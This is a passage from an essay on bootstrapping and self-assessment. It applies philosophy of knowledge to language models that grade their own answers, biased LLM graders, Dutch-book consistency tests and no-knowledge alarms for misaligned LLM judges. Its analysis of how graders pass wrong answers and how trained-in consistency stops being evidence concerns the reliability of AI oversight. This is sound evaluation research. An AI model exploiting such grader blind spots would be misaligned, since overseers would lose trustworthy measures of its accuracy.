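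Alston called this epistemic circularity. The writer has to rely on perception to arrive at the premises, but the argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because no premise states that perception is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why, on Alston's view, the argument can still justify its conclusion. If perceptual beliefs can be justified before anyone has justified the claim that perception is reliable, then the diary's premises can be justified, and so can the conclusion.

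This defence does little to help anyone who doesn't already know whether the source is reliable. A fortune-teller could keep a similar diary about a crystal ball, recording each vision and then marking it true because the crystal ball had shown it. On Alston's account, the diaries differ because perception is reliable and the crystal ball isn't, but nothing in either diary shows this difference.

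### Trusting a source before checking it

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends far beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know the source is reliable. Cohen calls this basic knowledge, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* names Alston, Goldman, Nozick, Pryor and Ernest Sosa among the many philosophers who allow it. If Roxanne can have basic knowledge of her fuel level, she seems able to learn far too easily that her gauge works.

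Van Cleve warned in 2003 that the obvious remedy, forbidding anyone to trust a source until they have shown that it is reliable, leads to scepticism. To check the gauge with a dipstick, Roxanne has to trust her eyes, and to compare today's result with yesterday's, she has to trust her memory. Under the rule she would have to check both first, but any check would rely on her eyes, her memory or some other faculty she hadn't yet checked, so she could never start. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) presents the difficulty as a dilemma about perception. It seems that we can't justifiably trust perception without a prior reason to think it reliable, and that we can't get such a reason without using perception.

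Van Cleve concluded that we can't avoid scepticism without allowing some bootstrapping. Crispin Wright tries to avoid both by arguing that people are entitled to trust a few basic sources, including perception, without evidence. A fuel gauge isn't one of these sources, so Roxanne would need evidence before relying on it. Cohen later proposed that people can reason their way to some trust in advance. For example, someone can suppose that a wall looks red, infer under that supposition that it is red, and conclude, before looking at any wall, that if it looks red it probably is. Critics answer that supposing you have an experience doesn't give you the justification that the experience itself would give.

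Markie, in *Easy Knowledge*, keeps both basic knowledge and closure, and questions whether the bootstrapping case is possible as Cohen describes it. So philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in the trust, in the deduction or in how the case is set up. But the factory doesn't have to settle all of this. It could allow its model to trust its own reasoning by default and still ask whether a file of the model's own verdicts is a reason to trust it more.

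### Investigations that can't lose

Titelbaum's diagnosis starts from an old idea in the philosophy of science: an investigation that couldn't count against a claim can't support it either. He defines a no-lose investigation by three conditions:

- Before it starts, the investigator isn't justified in believing the claim.
- She knows in advance that it won't leave her justified in believing that the claim is false.
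- She knows in advance that, if the claim is true, it will leave her justified in believing it.

In his example, a king hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man and tells true stories all evening. A theory on which the king may believe reports that are in fact reliable implies that he now has good reason to believe the rumour. That would be absurd, because he had arranged to hear such stories whether or not the rumour was true.

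Roxanne is in the same position if she knows how the gauge procedure works, because she will mark the gauge correct whatever it reads. Titelbaum adds that her brother drives the car or partly refills it every day, so no sequence of readings would look suspicious. If the car had instead stood in a locked garage overnight and the gauge had risen from "¼" to "full", she would have had evidence against the gauge without using a dipstick.

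Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and replied that some perfectly good processes can yield only one verdict. For example, the process by which people know that they are conscious can't lead them to conclude that they aren't. Titelbaum answers that this case fails his first condition, because anyone able to carry out the investigation is already justified in believing that they are conscious.

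Someone might also bootstrap without realising that the method can't fail. She doesn't meet Titelbaum's second and third conditions, but her conclusion seems no better supported than Roxanne's. He would answer that he is testing theories of justification, and that a theory under which her reasoning is justified would also justify it for someone who knew all about the method in advance.

He identifies four ways for a theory to rule out no-lose investigations. It can deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, give up closure, or follow Wright in granting some trust for free. The remaining option is to hold that people who lack justification for a belief can always tell that they lack it. Suppose this were true, and Roxanne reached the end of a no-lose investigation without being justified in trusting the gauge. She would notice. She also knows that if the gauge were reliable,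 she would now be justified. She could therefore conclude that it isn't reliable, which the second condition rules out. So she must end up justified whatever happens. But she can work all this out beforehand, and if she is certain to have good reason to trust the gauge next week, she has good reason to trust it now. That contradicts the first condition. (Titelbaum sets aside cases in which people lose their memories.)

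Reliabilists can't take this last option, because on their view people may be unable to tell whether their methods are reliable, just as the factory can't tell whether its model is reliable.

### Intermediate conclusions as evidence

Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, blames the way Roxanne generalises, comparing bootstrapping to drawing a conclusion from a small or biased sample. He argues that bootstrapping threatens even theories that require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it.

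His proposed rule, No Feedback, applies when a reasoner infers intermediate conclusions from some premises and then uses those conclusions to support a final one. If the original premises wouldn't make the final conclusion probable enough without the intermediate ones, the argument for it fails. Roxanne's original premises are ten readings, which a broken gauge could have produced just as well. She reaches her conclusion only by turning the readings into beliefs about the tank and using those beliefs as extra evidence, even though all their information about the tank came from the gauge.

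An example that Barnett adapts from Weisberg makes the error measurable. Charles has a barometer that reads either "high" or "low". He knows that it is either perfect or right 95% of the time, and considers these two possibilities equally likely. He should therefore be 97.5% confident in each reading, but he rounds up to certainty. After 100 days he is certain that the barometer has a perfect record, and concludes that it must be the perfect kind.

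A barometer that is right 95% of the time would give 100 correct readings in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). So if Charles had observed a perfect record, the odds that his barometer was the perfect kind would rise from 1:1 to about 170:1. But he has observed only the readings, and they leave the odds at 1:1. By rounding 97.5% up to 100% each day, he has turned a 50% probability into more than 99%. A model makes the same mistake if it treats answers that are 97.5% likely to be right as settled and then counts them as successes.

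Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that Weisberg's ban is too broad and that more modest restrictions, taken from an older discussion in the philosophy of science, are enough. They have a point, because people constantly build on intermediate conclusions. An engineer may infer from repair reports that four shafts were misaligned, and from this that the contractor who installed them is careless. Weisberg's rule permits this if the reports make carelessness probable enough, and forbids it if the engineer reached the conclusion only by treating the four probable diagnoses as certain. Few people could trace every conclusion back to the raw evidence to find out which had happened, so the rule works better as a warning about how to handle uncertainty than as a test for all reasoning.

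### Barnett's view of questionable sources

Barnett thinks the error comes earlier, because nobody may believe what a source indicates, on any subject, without first having justification to believe that the source is reliable. In his view, Roxanne's conclusion about the gauge is unjustified because her beliefs about the fuel were already unjustified, and using a questionable source to judge itself is no worse than using it to judge anything else.

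This explains Roxanne's mistake but not that of Charles, who knows from the start that his barometer is at least 95% reliable. Barnett therefore replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a graded one, based on expected reliability. To calculate this, you multiply each level of reliability that the source might have by the probability that it has that level, and add the results. If Roxanne thinks her gauge is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss, its expected reliability is

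0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

Suppose for simplicity that the gauge can only read "full" or "not full", that both levels are equally likely beforehand, and that the gauge has no bias towards either reading. When it reads "full", Roxanne should be 75% confident that the tank is full. Her opinion of the gauge shouldn't change, because a perfect gauge and a random one were both 50% likely to read "full". However many times she repeats this, she learns nothing about the gauge.

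The result changes if she already knows something about the tank. Suppose she drove a long way yesterday and thinks the tank has only a 10% chance of being full. A perfect gauge would read "full" 10% of the time, and a random one 50% of the time. If it reads "full", the probability that the gauge is perfect falls from 50% to about 17%, and she should put the chance of a full tank at only 25%. So a source's own outputs can be evidence about its reliability when the reader has other information to compare them with. If the factory knows that misaligned shafts cause about 20% of its hot-bearing faults, and the model blames misalignment for 90% of them, the factory can conclude that the model is making mistakes without checking any bearings.

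Barnett's view seems open to Van Cleve's objection, because it requires a thinker to have a reason to trust a source before using it. Barnett suggests avoiding the objection by applying this rule only to external sources, such as gauges and other people, and not to a thinker's own faculties, such as memory and reasoning. He only sketches this idea, and it is unclear how it would apply to a language model. The model's reasoning looks like a faculty of its own, but the model is as external to the factory manager as a gauge is, so the rule applies in full to the manager, at least.

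I find Barnett's calculation more persuasive than his prohibition. Even someone who thinks Roxanne is entitled to believe her first reading can accept that ten readings shouldn't change her opinion of the gauge.

### Briesen's defence of reliabilism

Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, argues that reliabilists can reject bootstrapping by their own standard. Bootstrapping always leads to the conclusion that a source is reliable, whether or not it is. It therefore often produces false beliefs, so it is an unreliable process and doesn't justify Roxanne's conclusion.

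Vogel had considered this reply and raised three objections. One was that every step in the process is reliable, so it is unclear how the whole could be unreliable. Briesen defers here to Weisberg, whose No Feedback rule implies that the final generalisation is at fault. Another was that we have no reason to classify Roxanne's reasoning as "bootstrapping" rather than as some more reliable type of process. Briesen replies that this is just the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway, and that any good solution must fit the common judgement that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified.

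Vogel's remaining objection was that reliabilists themselves need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen distinguishes two kinds of sceptic. One claims that our beliefs about the world are unjustified. Reliabilists can answer that these beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes, whether or not anyone has evidence that they do, and this answer isn't circular. The other sceptic claims that we aren't justified in believing that our beliefs are justified. Briesen concedes that reliabilists may have no answer to this sceptic if they reject circular reasoning, but thinks that answering the first is enough. That may be enough for a theory of justification, but the factory wants to know whether it is justified in believing that its model's conclusions are justified, which is the kind of claim the second sceptic disputes.

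Calling bootstrapping unreliable raises a further difficulty. Bootstrapping always leads to the conclusion that the tested source is reliable, so the share of its conclusions that are true equals the share of tested sources that are reliable. If 95% of the fuel gauges on the road work, drivers who bootstrap will be right about their gauges 95% of the time. That looks like a good process by a reliabilist's standard. Briesen can reply that the relevant type of process includes bootstrapping with crystal balls and broken clocks as well as car gauges, but then his defence depends heavily on how the generality problem is solved. It seems better to say that bootstrapping is worthless even where its conclusions are usually true, because it would lead to the same conclusion about the 5% of gauges that don't work.

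### A system that marks its own answers

Suppose a factory asks a language model 1,000 questions about machine faults, then asks it to mark its own answers. The model compares each answer with the one it would give as correct. The two are the same, so it scores 100%.

Suppose the factory considers only two possibilities, that the model is right 95% of the time or 55% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. At either accuracy, the model is certain to give itself 100%, however many answers it marks. The likelihood ratio of the score is therefore 1, and the odds stay even.

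A single answer checked by an oracle is more informative. If the answer is right, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the probability that this is the better model rises from 50% to 63%. If it is wrong, the ratio is 0.05/0.45, or one ninth, and the probability falls to 10%. If the oracle checks 20 answers and finds 19 right, the odds that this is the better model are about 3,600 to 1.

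A model's check of its own answers can be uninformative even if the model could fail it. Suppose the model rejects about one answer in ten, at random. Its score could in principle be very low, so this is no longer strictly a no-lose investigation. But its score will be about 90% whether its accuracy is 55% or 95%. A useful test has to reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

### A separate grader

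Instead of letting the model mark itself, the factory could use a second model as a grader. Suppose this grader passes every right answer but also passes a share *s* of the wrong ones. If the first model's accuracy is *a*, then a share *a* of all its answers are right and pass, while a share (1 − *a*) are wrong, of which *s* pass. The measured score is therefore

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

With 70% accuracy and *s* = 0.5, the measured score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%, so the apparent error rate is 15% when the true rate is 30%. The table gives the measured score for three levels of accuracy.

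| Share of wrong answers passed (*s*) | Accuracy 55% | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 85% | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 95.5% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the same as self-marking. As *s* rises, the scores of good and bad models get closer together. The best and worst models are 40 percentage points apart when the grader catches every error, but only four points apart when it misses 90% of them. A high score from a lenient grader is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A rejection is still strong evidence of an error, since this grader rejects only wrong answers, but rejections become rare.

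If the factory knew *s*, it could calculate accuracy from the measured score *m* as (*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.5, a score of 85% gives an accuracy of 70%. If it doesn't know *s*, the same score is also compatible with 85% accuracy and a perfect grader, or with 25% accuracy and *s* = 0.8. The score then sets only an upper limit on accuracy, and only if the grader passes every right answer. If the grader rejects 10% of the right answers and passes 40% of the wrong ones, a model with 90% accuracy also scores 85%.

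Estimating *s* requires answers that an oracle has shown to be wrong. If the factory has 30 of these and the grader passes 15, the estimate of *s* is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.68. Combined with a measured score of 85%, that interval puts the model's accuracy between 53% and 78%. The factory would have to check about 100 randomly chosen answers from a model with 70% accuracy to find 30 wrong ones. Those 100 checks would give an accuracy estimate of 70%, plus or minus nine points, without any grader. The grader's marks could narrow that interval somewhat, but they couldn't replace the checks.

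An easier way is to plant errors, much as Raj planted hidden causes in artificial work orders. The factory could write 200 wrong diagnoses and count how many the grader passes. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A grader will probably reject an implausible cause, such as a flat tyre making a pump overheat. Report 17, however, fits a misaligned shaft as well as it fits a lack of grease, so even a very capable grader that sees only the report has no basis for rejecting the wrong cause. For such errors *s* could be close to 1, and a better grader wouldn't lower it much. Just as Roxanne's dipstick measures the fuel independently of the gauge, the factory needs a check on the bearing that is independent of the report, such as an engineer's inspection.

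### Graders that favour their own kind

If *s* is the same for every model, as assumed so far, the grader inflates scores but still ranks the models correctly, because for any *s* below 1 the more accurate model gets the higher score. The order can change if the grader is more lenient towards some models than others.

Suppose Model A has 70% accuracy and Model B has 80%, and the grader is a close relative of Model A. The grader passes every right answer from both models, but it also passes 80% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. Model A scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94%, and Model B scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%, so the less accurate model comes out eight points ahead. If the factory used these scores to decide which model to buy, it would choose the worse one. If it used the passed answers as training data, it would train the next model on A's mistakes.

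A grader could favour models like itself in two ways. It might respond to something other than correctness, such as a familiar style of writing. Barnett mentions a human counterpart, the tendency to overrate one's own abilities. Or it might have no such preference but make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If the grader and Model A both learned from manuals that attribute hot bearings to misalignment, the grader will pass A's wrong diagnoses because it would have made them itself.

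Rewriting all the answers in one style before grading could reduce a bias towards familiar prose, but it would leave shared mistakes untouched. Switching to a grader from another developer helps with shared mistakes only if the new grader makes different ones, and two developers may well have trained their models on the same manuals. To check whether the new grader's mistakes are different, the factory would need answers from each model that an oracle has shown to be wrong, and would have to estimate *s* separately for each model. A single average could hide a large difference between models. If the grader passes 80 of 100 wrong answers from Model A and 30 of 100 from Model B, its overall rate of 55% is 25 percentage points too low for Model A and 25 too high for Model B.

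## Consistency: what contradictions prove without an answer key

To estimate how many wrong answers a grader passes, the factory needed answers that an oracle had shown to be wrong. Comparing two graders can reveal errors without them. If one grader passes the diagnosis in report 17 and the other rejects it, we know without inspecting the bearing that one of them has made a mistake.

### Contradictory statements

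A set of statements is logically consistent if they could all be true together. If they couldn't, at least one is false, whatever the facts are. Suppose the factory's model concludes that a contractor installed pump 3, that this contractor misaligned the shaft of every pump it installed, and that pump 3's shaft was properly aligned. Any two of these conclusions could be true together, but not all three, so a system that compared conclusions only in pairs would miss the contradiction. Among 100 conclusions there are 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three, and a contradiction can involve more than three.

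The contradiction doesn't show which of the three conclusions is false. The model could restore consistency by dropping any one of them, but if only one is false, two of the three choices would discard a true conclusion and keep the false one.

### Contradictory probabilities

Stated probabilities are consistent if they could all come from a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes. So the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities.

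The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected this kind of consistency to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a simple case. Someone assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial, and treats these numbers as fair prices. A bookmaker sells them two tickets, one paying $1 if the claim is true and the other paying $1 if it is false. The buyer pays $1.02 and is certain to get back $1. A set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit is called a Dutch book.

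De Finetti's theorem states that probabilities for a finite list of events are consistent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets at those probabilities that wins for certain. Consistency rules out a Dutch book because, if a single distribution produces all the probabilities, every bet priced at them has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and a bet that always won would have a positive one. The converse is more useful for testing, because it means every inconsistency, however well hidden, gives a bettor a way to win for certain.

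Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These should add up to the probability of a return between −1 and 1, but for that the model said 0.8167 instead of 0.7833. A bettor can exploit the gap with three bets, each with a stake of one third:

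- Bet on the first range, at a cost of 0.4000/3.
- Bet on the second range, at a cost of 0.3833/3.
- Sell a bet on the combined range, for 0.8167/3.

The bettor takes in 0.2722 and pays out 0.2611. If the return falls in the combined range, the bettor owes one third and collects one third from whichever of the first two bets won. If it falls outside that range, nobody owes anything. In every case the bettor makes a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

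With more events, a computer can search for the best set of bets. Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability of event *i*, *bᵢ* the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and *Mᵢⱼ* equal to 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's profit in outcome *j* is

Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

The computer looks for the stakes, with a total size of at most 1, that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. This guaranteed profit also equals the smallest amount *d* such that changing each probability by at most *d* can make them all consistent. In the example, moving each number by 0.011 gives 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which add up correctly (apart from rounding).

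Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes this test has passed every possible consistency test on the same answers. Asking about more events can still expose new contradictions.

### Measuring inconsistency in language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the test to 15 language models, using two stocks on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025, or 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed the model the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Those ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. With all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers, most of them from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

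GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model, with an average sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Even so, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so making its answers consistent would typically require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

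The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, some of the models had training data from after the test period. A model that had memorized what the stocks did would be both accurate and consistent without being good at forecasting.

Questions with more logical links between them produced more inconsistency. When GPT-OSS-120B also gave probabilities for combinations of two stocks' returns, the sure profit rose by 0.0024. Sets with tighter logical links were still less consistent in a further experiment with a fixed number of questions, so the increase wasn't only due to having more questions.

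Small changes in the prompt also affected consistency. The researchers added one of seven short notes that should have made no difference, such as the user mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes increased inconsistency, the worst by about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user offered an uninformed guess of "around 70%" or said they felt optimistic. Naming the company also increased inconsistency, and adding a news headline about the company increased it more, although both could be useful to a forecaster.

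Random variation explains little of this inconsistency. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging the repetitions helped only slightly. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions at once. A factory could get the same effect by asking its model for the probabilities of all possible causes of a fault together. The numbers would then probably add up to 100%, but that takes only arithmetic, so it would be weak evidence that the model understood the fault.

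Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average sure profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Calculating them didn't require waiting for the returns, which is the main attraction of consistency tests for a system without an answer key.

How well such a test predicts accuracy depends on which contradictions it checks for. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten kinds of check across a range of forecasting systems. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts, ranged from 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities to −0.36 for a check that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%. The negative correlation came from questions drawn from news articles, where systems that contradicted themselves more on this check tended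 to be more accurate.

### Repairs that help whatever the truth is

An inconsistency can sometimes show how to improve a forecast, even when nobody knows the outcome. Suppose the factory's model gives a 60% probability that a misaligned shaft caused fault 17 and, in another session, a 60% probability that something else did. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.26, whichever one it is. Changing both probabilities to 50% lowers the score to 0.25 in either case, a small but certain improvement.

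Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any inconsistent forecast there is a consistent one with a better total score in every possible outcome, and that no consistent forecast can be beaten in this way. The result covers the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

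A graph with the probability of misalignment on one axis and the probability of another cause on the other shows why. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there brings the forecast closer to both possible truths. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the true point, so by Pythagoras's theorem it falls by the square of the distance moved. That is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which takes the penalty from 0.52 to 0.50.

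But the repaired forecast may still be bad, because a repair only guarantees an improvement on the original forecast, which may have been terrible. A forecaster who knows nothing about pumps could also say 50% and score 0.25. If the shaft was misaligned, a model that gave 90% to misalignment and 20% to another cause would score 0.025, which is far better, although its numbers add up to 110%.

The guarantee also applies to the total score, so individual probabilities may get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest consistent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both numbers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first number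 was right and the repair makes it worse. The expected total score still improves in the second case, because the score for the second number improves by more than the score for the first worsens, but someone who cares only about the first question gets a worse forecast.

Not every consistent revision helps. The factory could also replace its two 60% estimates with 90% for misalignment and 10% for another cause. If the shaft was fine, the average score would worsen from 0.26 to 0.81.

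Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answer to each question using its answers to related ones. The system became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. This result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions but not a better answer to the original one.

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to remove inconsistencies from forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made using web searches. Moving each set of related forecasts to the nearest consistent one improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. A language model with no special training removed every inconsistency the researchers measured but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method, which improved the score by 9.3%, used a smaller model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before revising it. Without that reasoning,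 the gain was only 2.7%. But the researchers trained this model partly on questions whose outcomes were known, so the 9.3% gain depended in part on an answer key.

### Finding the wrong number

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which of several inconsistent answers is wrong. Potash tested seven models on problems that included diagnosing a pump with exactly one of three faults: a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake. Each model read an inspection log and answered seven questions in separate sessions. The questions were how likely the pump was to fail within 30 days, how likely each fault was, and how likely failure would be given each fault.

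Suppose a model gives the three faults probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and says that the pump would fail in 80%, 40% and 10% of such cases. Together these imply an overall probability of failure of

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 54%

If the model's direct answer is 70%, at least one of its seven numbers must be wrong. The direct answer might be too high, or it might be right and the model might have underestimated how often pumps with clogged intakes fail.

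Potash had constructed the problems and could calculate the correct probabilities. In every model, when there was a large gap between the direct answer and the answer implied by the other numbers, the direct answer's error was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when there was almost no gap. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were usually further from the truth than its implied answers, but the reverse was usually true for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A factory that tested only Gemini and then trusted the implied answers from Haiku would often use the less accurate answer.

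The models also made mistakes when their answers agreed. Where there was almost no gap, the average error was still equivalent to roughly five to ten percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of this error came from problems in which each model had to interpret words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Still, a model that misreads "usually" the same way in all seven sessions can be wrong without contradicting itself.

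### An alarm for graders

The same logic applies to graders. Suppose two graders mark 100 diagnoses as right or wrong and disagree on 30. On each of the 30, exactly one grader is mistaken, so they have made at least 30 errors between them. At least one grader therefore made 15 or more, and they can't both be more than 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100, they could both be perfect, both wrong every time, or anything in between. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) states that complete agreement excludes no possible evaluation.

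This reasoning can also check whether graders meet a required standard. Suppose the factory wants each grader to pass at least 80% of the right diagnoses and reject at least 80% of the wrong ones. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, use an example with 100 items in which one grader gives a particular answer 60 times and the other gives it 20 times. If that answer is "pass", the second grader passed only 20 diagnoses, so it can have passed 80% of the right ones only if at most 25 are right. But then at least 75 are wrong, and the first grader, which rejected only 40, rejected at most about 53% of them. At least one grader must therefore fall short, however many diagnoses are right.

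The factory still can't tell which grader is at fault. If 20 diagnoses are right, the second grader could be perfect, and if 60 are right, the first could be. With a requirement of 50% instead of 80%, the totals would prove nothing, because both graders could meet it if, for instance, 30 diagnoses were right.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this into a general procedure for any number of possible answers:

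1. Suppose that the unknown answer key contains a certain number of items of each kind.
2. List the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that each grader could have given. They can't be negative, and they have to add up both to the supposed number of items of each kind and to the number of times the grader gave each answer.
3. Check whether any of these possibilities would let every grader meet the requirement.
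4. Repeat this for every possible answer key, and sound the alarm only if the answer is always no.

Steps 2 and 3 form an integer linear program. The alarm has no false positives, because the real answer key is always among those the procedure checks, so the alarm would not go off if every grader met the requirement. Comparing the graders item by item makes the alarm more sensitive, since two graders could each pass 50 of 100 diagnoses and still disagree on every one.

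The guarantee holds only if the calculation is right, and in the main published example it seems not to be. The example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders decide which of two chatbot answers is better or call it a tie. A panel of the benchmark's authors preferred answer A five times and answer B ten times, with ten ties. GPT-4 preferred A four times and B 18 times, with three ties. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals would set off the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%. But the following answer key fits them:

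| Correct answer | Items | Panel right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B is better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under this key, both graders are right on at least two thirds of the items of every kind, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. The key also fits the published counts of how often the two graders agreed and disagreed. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that GPT-4 got only about 14% of the ties right, judging by the votes of human experts, so one grader did fall below 50% on that kind of item, although the totals didn't prove it.

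The method can also put a limit on the quality of gold labels. MT-Bench's human experts agree with each other about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key based on experts who disagree should report such a limit. The limit holds only if each item has one correct answer, which is doubtful when the question is which of two chatbot answers is better.

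### Consistent and wrong

The alarm will never detect a mistake that all the graders share, such as one they learned from the same manuals. A single model can also be consistent and wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and so gives a probability of 1 to every event that includes such a rise and 0 to every event that doesn't. The probabilities add up and no Dutch book can be made against them, although the forecast is absurd. A model that answers "misaligned shaft, 100%" to every fault report is consistent in the same way.

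A thorough enough test catches some uninformative strategies. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% would pass several of their checks, including the one that compares a claim with its denial. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the same forecaster would give 50% to each of four ranges that can't overlap, so a bettor could make a sure profit of 0.25 per unit staked. But a forecaster who gave each range 25%, every day and for every stock, would pass.

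A consistency test can reveal more or less depending on how the conclusions are connected. If the factory's 100 reports concern unrelated machines, and each fault has two possible causes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of diagnoses, all of them consistent but only one entirely correct.

Suppose 90% of accurate models pass a consistency test and 60% of inaccurate ones do. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a pass raises a 50% probability that a model is accurate to 60%. If developers train all their models to pass, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no longer evidence of accuracy. The same problem affects systems that choose their own training labels for consistency. Agreement between sources can be much stronger evidence than passing such a test, but only with some assurance that the sources wouldn't all make the same mistake, and logic alone can't provide that assurance.

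## Mutual support: when agreement is evidence of truth

When the factory's model diagnoses misaligned shafts in four faulty pumps that the same contractor installed, its diagnoses support each other. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined claims as mutually supporting when each becomes more probable if the others are true. Betting tests of stated probabilities can't detect mutual support, because four unrelated diagnoses could also pass every such test.

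### Coherentism

Coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. It is partly a response to a regress of reasons. The model's reason for a diagnosis might be a belief about hot bearings, which needs a reason of its own, and so on. Foundationalists end the regress with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) denies that justification runs along a chain. It argues that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and that a single belief is justified if it belongs to such a system.

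The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's five criteria for coherence:

- The system must be logically consistent.
- It should also be probabilistically consistent, so it loses coherence if it contains both a claim and the belief that this claim is very improbable.
- Inferential connections between its beliefs add coherence, and they add more if they are numerous and strong.
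- It loses coherence if it splits into parts with few inferential connections between them.
- It loses coherence if it contains anomalies that it can't explain.

BonJour said little about how to combine these criteria, so it is unclear how to compare a system that has more connections with one that has fewer anomalies. Larger systems also tend to have more connections, so the encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. But true conclusions can be unconnected. If the factory's 100 reports concern unrelated machines, 100 correct diagnoses would score badly.

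### Coherent stories that are false

The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it can't show that any of them match the world. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel may be more coherent than reality. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, we can imagine equally coherent systems that contradict it. The factory could blame its four pump failures on a careless contractor or on a supplier who sold it a bad batch of grease that month, and someone could develop either story until every detail fitted.

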